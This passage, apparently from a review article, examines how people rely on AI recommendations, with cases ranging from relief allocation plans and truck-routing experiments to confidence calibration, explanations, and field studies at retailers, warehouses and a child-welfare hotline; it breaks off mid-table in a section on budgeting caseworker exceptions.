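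Papers also use the same word for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for overreliance that divides harmful switches by all disagreements, which here gives 6 out of 35, or 17%. Dividing by only the cases in which the coordinator was right and the system wrong gives 6 out of 10, or 60%. A single combined score can also mislead, because it rises when people follow more advice from a system that is usually right. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* raised such a score by two to four percentage points without clearly making people more discerning.

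Schemmer and colleagues' measures also leave out cases where the person and the system start with the same mistake. A coordinator who uses the same outdated headcount as the system will choose the same wrong plan, and neither formula will count it. The measures also require people to decide alone before seeing the recommendation, and a coordinator with 40 sites could not draw up a complete plan that way. Most of the research has avoided this problem by using simpler tasks. Raees and Papangelis note that the research mostly covers answers that are either right or wrong, and that 20 of the 22 experiments recruited laypeople.

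### When plans are better or worse by degrees

The quality of an allocation plan is usually a matter of degree. If North has 239 people instead of the 300 on file, East plus West would reach one more person than the recommended North plus West. If North is empty, East plus West would reach 240 more. A count of accepted and rejected plans records accepting the recommendation as the same mistake in both cases, and it leaves out edits by a coordinator that make a plan slightly better.

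For quantities such as boxes of medicine, researchers sometimes calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the recommendation divided by the gap between their initial choice and the recommendation. If a planner meant to send 100 boxes, sees a recommendation of 200 and sends 150, the weight is 0.5. But this again measures influence, not whether 150 was a better number than 100.

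Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure results instead, in whatever unit matters for the task. Suppose a coordinator's own plan would reach 440 people on each of ten days. The system's plan would reach 500 on six of the days and 380 on the other four, and the information available is enough to tell which days are which. Three averages set the scale:

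- The **baseline** is the better result from always using one source. Always following the system reaches 452 people a day and never following it reaches 440, so the baseline is 452.
- The **benchmark** is the result of choosing the better plan every day, which is 476.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the best possible result for someone who follows the system exactly as often as this coordinator did.

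Guo and colleagues then split the coordinator's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual result) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss from following it on the wrong days. The table compares two coordinators who reach the same number of people.

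| | Coordinator C | Coordinator D |
|---|---|---|
| Good system plans followed (of 6) | 5 | 4 |
| Bad system plans followed (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Constrained benchmark | 464 | 476 |
| Actual result | 452 | 452 |
| Reliance loss | 50% | 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 50% | 100% |

D follows the system on six days out of ten, which is the right number, but does no better than someone who always follows it. Telling D how often the system is right would not help, because D already acts as if they knew. D needs help judging each plan. C needs that help too, but would also benefit from learning that they should follow the system less often.

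This method resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier work. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. Yet often most of their mistakes come from following wrong advice. Both can be true if people follow too little advice overall and choose poorly which advice to follow.

The benchmark uses only the information available when the coordinator decides. If nothing could have revealed that North's headcount was old, approving the plan adds nothing to either loss. This is fair to the coordinator, but low losses therefore don't show that the plans served people well.

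### Four truck advisers of unequal quality

Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, tested plans of varying quality in a task close to the relief example. They recruited 247 people online to send three types of truck to delivery regions and earn as much revenue as possible. Long-haul trucks could cover up to three neighbouring regions and short-haul trucks up to two. On each of four maps, a different simulated adviser proposed an allocation worth 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the highest possible score. The flawed proposals looked plausible, but the researchers designed them so that a careful novice could find and fix the faults.

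People's stated trust rose only weakly with an adviser's accuracy. They trusted the perfect adviser significantly more than the worst one (p = 0.02), and the advisers they ranked highest tended to be more accurate. However, accuracy accounted for only 1.5% to 6.5% of the variation in trust, depending on the map, and trust fell after the first map regardless of the adviser's quality.

People submitted significantly better plans with the perfect adviser than with any of the other three. Frame and colleagues conclude that noticing a poor adviser doesn't protect people from its proposals, possibly because they stay too close to the plan they start from. That explanation is plausible but untested. The experiment had no group that planned without an adviser, so the difference could arise because people do better when given the right answer, even if wrong answers do no harm.

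People didn't simply copy the proposals either. The adviser's accuracy accounted for less than 4% of the variation in their results on the first two maps and had no significant effect on the last two. If people had copied the proposals, it would have accounted for nearly all the variation. Their average score was about 75%, while someone who left all four proposals unchanged would average 70%. If the paper scored people and advisers in the same way, checking the proposals improved results very little.

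People who said they were more familiar with algorithms tended to trust the advisers more (r = 0.25) and score lower (r = −0.34). The same pattern held for familiarity with route planning. These were online workers rating themselves, so professional dispatchers might do better, but an agency shouldn't assume that confident coordinators are careful.

### Learning what a confidence score means

The people in the truck experiment saw each adviser once. In *Learning to Trust* (March 2026), Li and Steyvers gave 200 people 50 chances to learn about the same AI. On each trial, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half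 the time.

For some participants the scores were roughly accurate. For others they were too high, too low or reversed, so that the AI was more often right when its score was low.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

When the scores were too high, people at first accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. Justified trust should produce this pattern, which appears here in people's decisions rather than in their ratings.

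Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's reported confidence, and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The person's baseline trust is b, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in the AI's confidence. After each trial, b and w change in proportion to the gap between v and the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong.

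At a reported confidence of 50%, the last term is zero, so only b matters. For people whose AI gave inflated scores, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. They treated "50% confident" as a 65% chance of being right at the start and a 13% chance by the end.

Reversed scores were much harder to learn. By the later trials, 44% of the people who saw them were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. People apparently find it easier to correct for exaggeration than to stop believing that a higher score means a better answer.

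The conditions were unusually favourable. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that using them perfectly would have given 97% accuracy. Feedback was instant and unambiguous, and the 50 trials took about nine minutes. A coordinator who approves one plan a day would need seven weeks to see 50 results. In Sierra Leone, where planners divide medicines once a quarter, it would take twelve and a half years.

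### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on what happens without feedback. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might be wrong.

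On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. The adviser persuaded 95% of students on the fifth question when it had been right on all four earlier ones, 80% when its record was mixed, and 61% when it had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, 128 students were not told the correct answers, and the adviser's record made little difference, with figures of 90%, 88% and 89% in the same order.

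Participants had been least sure of their answers to those fifth questions. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
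|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the advisers was not significant. With feedback, students were much better at resisting the bad adviser, but when the good adviser was wrong for the first time, two-thirds of the students who had it gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. They relied on it too much even though its record justified their trust. An operator can use a system's track record to decide how often to follow it, which reduces reliance loss, but not to identify the cases where it is wrong.

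Students relied heavily on the advisers from the start. In the first experiment's opening discussion, before anyone had seen a result, the advisers persuaded 56% to 80% of the students who disagreed with them. By the fourth discussion, feedback had raised the figure to 95% for the adviser that was always right and lowered it to 35% for the one that was always wrong. In the fourth experiment, a newer language model persuaded students in 83% of opening disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers.

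Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with trust in these systems and lose it, rather than building it over time. The results mostly fit that description, but in one comparison in the fourth experiment, a good record raised the language model's success from 74% to 90%, so people also gained some trust.

Participants' ratings of the advisers reflected reliability better than their decisions did. In the second experiment, even without feedback, they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), yet they followed both equally. In the truck experiment, participants' trust also tracked the advisers' quality, but their plans stayed poor. A questionnaire alone would have made both groups look better protected from bad advice than they were.

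The language model's skill at arguing explains part of the effect. In the third experiment, a hint with no discussion persuaded 17% of students, while a conversation persuaded 42%. A solver's plan without commentary is more like the hint. But those students already knew the right answer, whereas a coordinator usually has no finished plan to defend.

### Why real plans teach so little

Jones and colleagues point out that, outside the laboratory, feedback on advice may arrive late, depend on many other causes or never come. Feedback on allocation plans has all of these problems.

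Suppose one plan reaches 40 more people a day than another on average, but weather and attendance make the daily totals vary with a standard deviation of 100. By the usual statistical standards, an agency would need about 98 days with each plan to have a good chance of detecting the difference, so a coordinator who judges by last week's total is mostly reacting to changes in weather and attendance.

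Users can also see outcomes only for the plans they approve. A coordinator who approves a flawed plan may hear that the trucks arrived at an empty village, but one who rejects a sound plan never learns that it would have worked, so their unnecessary distrust goes uncorrected.

People may also draw the wrong conclusions from the results they do get. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval game in which they divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. The players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send for defence and another how many for attack, but neither gave the best advice.

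Players scored higher when they sent out defenders late and gradually, while the timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often changed the wrong part of their allocation, switching to a late attack and leaving their defence as it was. A coordinator might make a similar mistake after a bad week and stop believing the road reports when the headcounts were at fault. Parakh and Feigh attribute the players' mistake to the delay between the decisions and the final score. Their study can't confirm this, because no group received quicker feedback and everyone could see a running score.

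Short experiments can miss such changes altogether. In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reported that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with the way users change as they gain experience. They divide the overall effect at any given time into two parts:

immediate effect = result with assistance for the first time − result with no assistance

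habituation effect = result with assistance all along − result with assistance for the first time

Suppose that, six months into a trial, coordinators without the system make 70 correct decisions out of 100. Those who have just received it make 80, and those who have had it throughout make 72. The immediate effect is +10 and the habituation effect is −8, which leaves an overall gain of 2. A one-day study would measure only the immediate gain of 10. The loss might occur because coordinators stopped checking the system's recommendations, or because they grew tired of its warnings and ignored them. Habituation can also be positive if people learn from experience when to follow the system.

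### Trusting a system that decides as you would

Some allocation decisions have no agreed right answer to score them against. Experienced battlefield medics, for example, disagree about whom to treat first when supplies are short. In the Moment, a programme funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA, tries instead to base trust in an algorithm on its similarity to trusted people. DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals decisions made by people and by algorithms, without identifying which were which, and ask whom they would put in charge. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the goal of a numerical alignment score that would measure this similarity and help establish appropriate trust in the algorithm.

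Kitware, one of the contractors, explains its approach in *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026). Its system, which uses language models, assesses each possible action against attributes such as the decision-maker's priorities. It then recommends an action and gives reasons that a person can challenge.

The programme's evaluation team studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics (McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*). The team measured four attributes, including how much each person favoured patients from their own unit and prioritised their own safety. Participants then rated their trust in several decision-makers, some set to resemble them and others to differ.

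Participants trusted the AI more when its decisions were more similar to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Participants also chose the matched AI over an unmatched one in 85% of forced choices, but a forced choice records even a slight preference, so this figure doesn't show that the preference was strong. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal paper, reports the same link between similarity and trust.

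Similar priorities are a reasonable basis for trusting a system's objective. A coordinator who thinks the longest wait should count most, and sees a system put South first for that reason, has evidence that they share an objective, but not that the system has the right headcount for South. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate must weigh shared values together with the accuracy of the system's beliefs and the range of actions it can take. McVay and colleagues varied the values, but their slides describe no test in which an AI shared a medic's priorities but had incorrect information.

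A match between the AI's priorities and the operator's also does not protect the people affected. A medic who favours patients from their own unit may trust an AI that does the same, but the wounded from other units would have good reason not to trust it.

Outside the military, too, people take agreement as a sign of reliability. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, one participant saw no reason for distrust because "everything fits with my own clinical judgment". Agreement is some evidence when the second opinion is independent, but if the coordinator and the system both took North's population from the same old list, their agreement adds none. It also makes a recount less likely. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely once they agree with its conclusion.

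## When do explanations help people catch a bad plan?

An explanation can be accurate and still make a bad plan look good. If North has 230 people, not the 300 on file, East plus West would reach 440 people and the recommended plan only 430. Yet the system would still report that serving East reaches 60 fewer people. Likewise, if South should come first because it has waited longest, the system will still count serving it as a loss.

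To notice such mistakes, the coordinator has to compare the explanation with information from outside the system, such as a phone call from North. Few experiments have tested this with allocation plans, but many have tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

### More agreement with good and bad advice alike

Some early experiments used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants, so participants could score well just by agreeing with it. Bansal and colleagues (2021) used tasks in which people and the AI did about equally well, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. Explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and people did no better than when they saw the answers alone (summarised in Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*).

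*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, roughly the gap between the two averages in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

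Whether people working with an AI did better than either alone depended largely on which was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study in which the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a coordinator who knows the district may judge the system's road reports well but its arithmetic poorly.

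In October 2026 the same team published a larger analysis of generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and checked samples of the agents' work. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence.

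This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone (p = 0.002). That doesn't show the explanations helped anyone spot errors, because people also score higher when they agree more often with an AI that outperforms them. The analysis was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in other ways.

Explanations can improve people's decisions on average while making them worse when the AI is wrong. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 257 medical students each assessed 15 real cases. The students estimated how likely different diagnoses were, saw advice from GPT-4, and revised their estimates, with a reward for accuracy. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it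 by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

Weighting the two effects by how often each occurred gives a small net gain:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 points

The paper reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but that figure appears to leave out the losses from wrong advice. Counting them makes the gain smaller, and explanations would do more harm than good if each mistake they caused did more than about 2.6 times as much damage as each mistake they prevented.

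The explanations had the largest effect on students who were least sure of their own diagnosis. These students gained 13.8 points when the advice was right and lost 14.4 when it was wrong. Rationales similarly swayed MIT Solve's screeners most on matters of opinion. Explanations may therefore help a coordinator who is new to a district the most, but such a coordinator may also be the easiest to mislead.

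Explanations of plans often give a predicted outcome, such as "serving East would reach 60 fewer people". *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of explanation in a pilot study. It asked 121 laypeople whether to lend money to each of 12 applicants. An AI recommended a decision on each applicant and was wrong about four of them. Some participants also saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each choice.

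People who saw predicted outcomes followed 70.9% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.0% for people who saw only the recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). A third group saw which facts about applicants most influenced the AI's recommendations, and followed 62.5% of the wrong ones. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups, because people who saw predicted outcomes also tended to follow more of the right recommendations.

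The increase came mostly from cases where the AI predicted a loss. In those cases, people who saw an explanation followed its advice 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for people who didn't, though this difference was also inconclusive (p = 0.08). The result is still a reason for caution about contrastive explanations, because comparing alternatives with an optimal plan makes almost all of them look like losses.

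Explanations may also help and hurt at the same time. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, June 2026) reports on 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduced how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But transparency also made the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the decision, and people who held these beliefs more strongly gave up right answers more often. The researchers varied the explanations but not the beliefs, so they can't be sure that the beliefs caused people to switch.

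### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that many explanations fail because they save people no work. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may simply accept the answer. A simple calculation captures the idea. Let R be the value of a right answer to the person, p the chance that the AI is right, and c the effort of checking, in the same units as R. Accepting the answer unchecked is worth pR on average. Checking is worth R − c, if it always leads to the right answer. It is therefore worth the effort only when

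c < (1 − p) × R.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answer is worthwhile when the effort is less than a fifth of the value of a right answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it brings the effort below that limit. It should make no difference when the task is so easy that people would check anyway, or when the explanation is hard to use.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a route to the suggested exit. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

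| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted the route in an easy maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted the route in a medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted the route in a hard maze | Lower |
| Described the route in words ("left, up, right") | No clear change |
| Changed the route's colour after it crossed a wall | None left, among 15 people |
| Raised the bonus for each right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Lower |

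The last study measured how much pay people would give up to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route when the maze was of medium difficulty than when it was easy, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. This fits the idea that people value explanations for the effort they save.

These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, because the experiments measured people's choices and directly varied the effort and the reward. But the explanations were unusually helpful, since every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A coordinator reviewing a plan based on an outdated headcount would see no such mistake.

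By the same calculation, if a system is right 98% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if the effort it takes amounts to less than 2% of the value of a right answer. As systems improve, people have less reason to check, so a larger share of the remaining bad plans may get through.

### Which parts of a plan can an operator check?

Some claims about a plan are much easier to check than others.

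| Claim | How the coordinator could check it | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| North and West need no more than 10 trucks | Add 6 and 4 | Seconds |
| North and East don't fit together | Add 6 and 5 | Seconds |
| No feasible plan reaches more people | Compare all the combinations | Minutes for four sites, impossible by hand for 40 |
| North has 300 people | Phone someone there or order a recount | Minutes to days |
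| North will still have 300 people when the trucks arrive | Wait and see | Impossible before the decision |

If explanations help by making a plan easier to check, they should help most with feasibility. A short conflict set makes a plan easier to check in roughly the way the highlighted route did for a maze. Explanations should help less with optimality, because a contrastive explanation lets the coordinator test a hunch, but the coordinator still has to trust the solver to have found the best alternative. A forecast may be impossible to check until it is too late to change the plan.

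An easy check doesn't help people who don't think to make it. Most people trusted the currency-exchange plan, for example, even though it broke a rule from their tutorial. Software can check such rules itself and mark any violation, as the colour change did in the maze, but it can't check whether families have left North.

That suggests leaving the arithmetic to the software and having the coordinator spend time on the headcounts and the objective. The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for this. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results relative to the stronger of the two working alone (p = 0.031). The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, not as proof that dividing the work caused the improvement.

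An explanation can also make a headcount easier to check. A coordinator told only that "North has 300 people" might order a full recount. If the explanation adds that the count is 12 days old and that the recommendation changes below 240, one phone call might be enough to find out whether the number has fallen that far. If people check more when checking takes less effort, more coordinators would make the call. The maze studies can't confirm this, because their participants had everything they needed on the screen.

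People may also need to learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each decision. People who had explanations but no such feedback did worse with the AI than the person or the AI did alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but this figure rests on only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero.

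None of these studies varied the feedback within one experiment, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The results of Marusich and colleagues also count against it, since the explanations they tested increased reliance on wrong predictions even though people received feedback after every decision. Feedback on allocation plans is rarely quick or clear enough to teach this lesson anyway.

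### Do warnings about the system's weaknesses help?

According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most remedies for overreliance either help people understand how reliable the system is or make them weigh the evidence for themselves.

The simplest way to show reliability is to tell people about a system's limits before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested five introductions to an AI that assessed photographs of skin lesions for cancer. One introduction showed that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the AI's score. Afterwards, 418 people in the UK rated their trust in 15 of the AI's predictions and estimated each one's accuracy.

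The warning was the only introduction that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. The set of cases people saw had a much larger effect, and the match didn't steadily improve as they saw more cases. Participants didn't have to accept or reject the advice, so the study can't show that such warnings prevent bad decisions. The Mars-landing experiment is stronger evidence for giving people relevant context, because its participants followed less of the wrong advice.

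Another approach is to show which parts of an answer are uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no uncertainty information. Others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

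None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, which didn't help because half its answers were wrong. Scores for each step led people to do fewer web searches and check fewer links. Similarly, if a relief system put an uncertainty score beside every headcount, the coordinator might study the scores instead of phoning the villages, even though only a call would reveal that families had left.

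Showing the separate judgements behind a recommendation can also make people less likely to reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The extra information made people accept right advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%).

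People followed the advice more when the two judgements agreed and behaved much the same as before when they disagreed. The researchers had picked the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases. Agreement was therefore no sign of accuracy, though it might be in a real system, and participants had no evidence for treating it as one. The paper suggests showing the separate judgements only when they conflict, but this still needs testing.

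Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. They calculate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always explaining. The proposal depends on confidence being low when the advice is wrong. But a solver can assign high confidence to a plan based on a wrong headcount, and the rule would then show the explanation in a case where it could do harm.

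### Does it help to make people think first?

Some designs make people stop and think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these designs reduced overreliance, according to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But people also rejected more of the AI's correct answers, and they performed worst with the designs they liked and trusted most.

The most direct method is to ask for the person's own answer first. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in teams that had to agree on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates and then giving a final, scored answer. The teams seldom dropped a right answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7%) and somewhat more often failed to adopt a right suggestion (3.9%).

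These low rates are encouraging, but every team answered first, so the study can't show whether answering first prevented mistakes. The players were also experts who had practised this kind of question for years. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question seemed useful, since teams given them abandoned wrong answers 12% more often.

Answering first also carried a risk. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion more often, 64.5% of the time. This could also happen to a coordinator who works from the same outdated list as the system.

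For a large plan, it would be more practical to ask the coordinator how many people they think are in North before showing them the system's figure of 300. An answer of 230 would reveal the disagreement immediately, while asking for a complete plan might not. This would work only if the coordinator had a separate source of information, and it has not been tested.

Buçinca and colleagues looked for a way to get some of the benefit without asking people to answer first. In their 2025 experiment, 628 people had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For some, the AI compared its recommendation with the exercise a layperson would probably have picked and explained the difference. This group later made better choices without the AI than people who had seen only reasons for the recommendation, and was no less accurate while using it.

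A version that waited for people to make their own choice before showing the comparison made no significant difference to learning or accuracy, but people felt less competent and less free to choose. The predicted comparison is therefore a good option for training, since coordinators who become better at planning may catch more mistakes later. It is less clear that it reduces overreliance. With AI help, people got 54% to 58% of the answers right, depending on the type of explanation, while the AI alone got 71.4% right.

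The method also has a weakness when the AI is wrong. In the experiment, the AI's wrong recommendations were the exercises that laypeople were most likely to choose by mistake, and the explanation compared each one with their next most likely mistake. Neither was the best exercise, so the comparison couldn't lead people to the right answer. In the relief operation, a comparison with East plus West would at least show the right answer, though the explanation would still give reasons against it.

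## What happens when organisations use such recommendations?

People in experiments usually judge unfamiliar cases for an hour or so. Staff who use a system at work know much more about their cases, but they have queues to clear and managers to answer to. Several field studies show how often such staff overrule recommendations, and some show whether they were right to. Few of these studies vary the explanation the way the MIT Solve experiment did, so they reveal more about how much staff rely on recommendations than about how explanations affect that reliance.

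### Car parts and packing boxes

A US retailer of replacement car parts had a tool that flagged poorly performing products for removal from its stores. The tool forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) compared stores that followed the buyers' overrides with randomly selected stores that ignored them. In the 12-month trial, which covered more than 30,000 products, overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

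For products new to the market, however, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account of the experiment. Overrides did harm only for established and declining products, but these made up most of the range.

The buyers probably did better on new products because they talked to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore see demand for a new part before the retailer does. The tool had no sales history for new parts. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned about these conversations from interviews. The experiment didn't vary what buyers knew, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

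The trial is good evidence about the buyers' decisions because it shows what happened with and without the same overrides, although nobody measured their trust. The buyers relied too little on the tool for old products and were right to doubt it for new ones. A relief coordinator's judgement may likewise be most useful at a newly opened camp.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports a similar pattern. Managers improved forecasts by overriding them when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but their overrides could make results worse when the managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

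Some overrides have little to do with better information. At the Alibaba Group's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack, in what order and in which box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Workers sometimes did so because they had information the algorithm lacked and a better solution, and sometimes because they couldn't follow the instructions exactly or didn't want to.

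The researchers trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The workers didn't necessarily trust the new instructions more, since the researchers had changed them to suit what workers were likely to do anyway. But the trial shows that making a plan more practical may be a better response to overrides than improving the explanation of the original plan.

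### Faulty scores on a child-welfare hotline

Workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, and the county can investigate only some of them. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children will come to harm or need help later. If the tool estimates a very high risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

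A technical fault then gave some reports the wrong score, often because the software read zeros in place of a family's past records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

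The workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Before it existed, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have carried the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71% of those that should have carried it.

| Reports, by what the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory, all reports | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
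| Score of 11–15, all other reports | About 30% |

Later home visits suggest that workers were right to discount the low scores. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. They also had experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they analysed past decisions and couldn't test each factor separately. The workers also may not have realised that any score was wrong, because judging reports mainly by the call and the records would produce the same pattern.

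They were less successful when scores were too high. They still investigated most of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, and they showed no clear tendency to discount inflated scores below the top range.

The tool displayed no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have noticed a zero where the records showed several earlier reports. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. This is a concern because, in an experiment, people who saw a confidence score for each step of an answer checked fewer links.

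### When should a caseworker make an exception?

Overriding a recommendation often uses up something scarce, such as a free bed or a supervisor's patience. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can make only a limited number of exceptions. In each period, two households need one housing place. The standard policy gives it to the household in greater need, but the other household may benefit more. The gain from making an exception is then

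gain = max(0, benefit to the less needy household − benefit to the needier household).

The model takes the number of exceptions as fixed and works out when to use them. With τ periods left, including this one, and k exceptions left, the caseworker should make an exception only if it produces a gain of at least

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining periods. The formula gives the value of saving the exception for later.

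Suppose a caseworker has one exception to use over two days, and an exception would bring no gain on half of all days. On the first day, the threshold for using it is the average gain available on the second. The table compares two invented situations, with gains measured in extra weeks of stable housing.

| | Gains are all alike | Most gains are small, a few are large |
|---|---|---|
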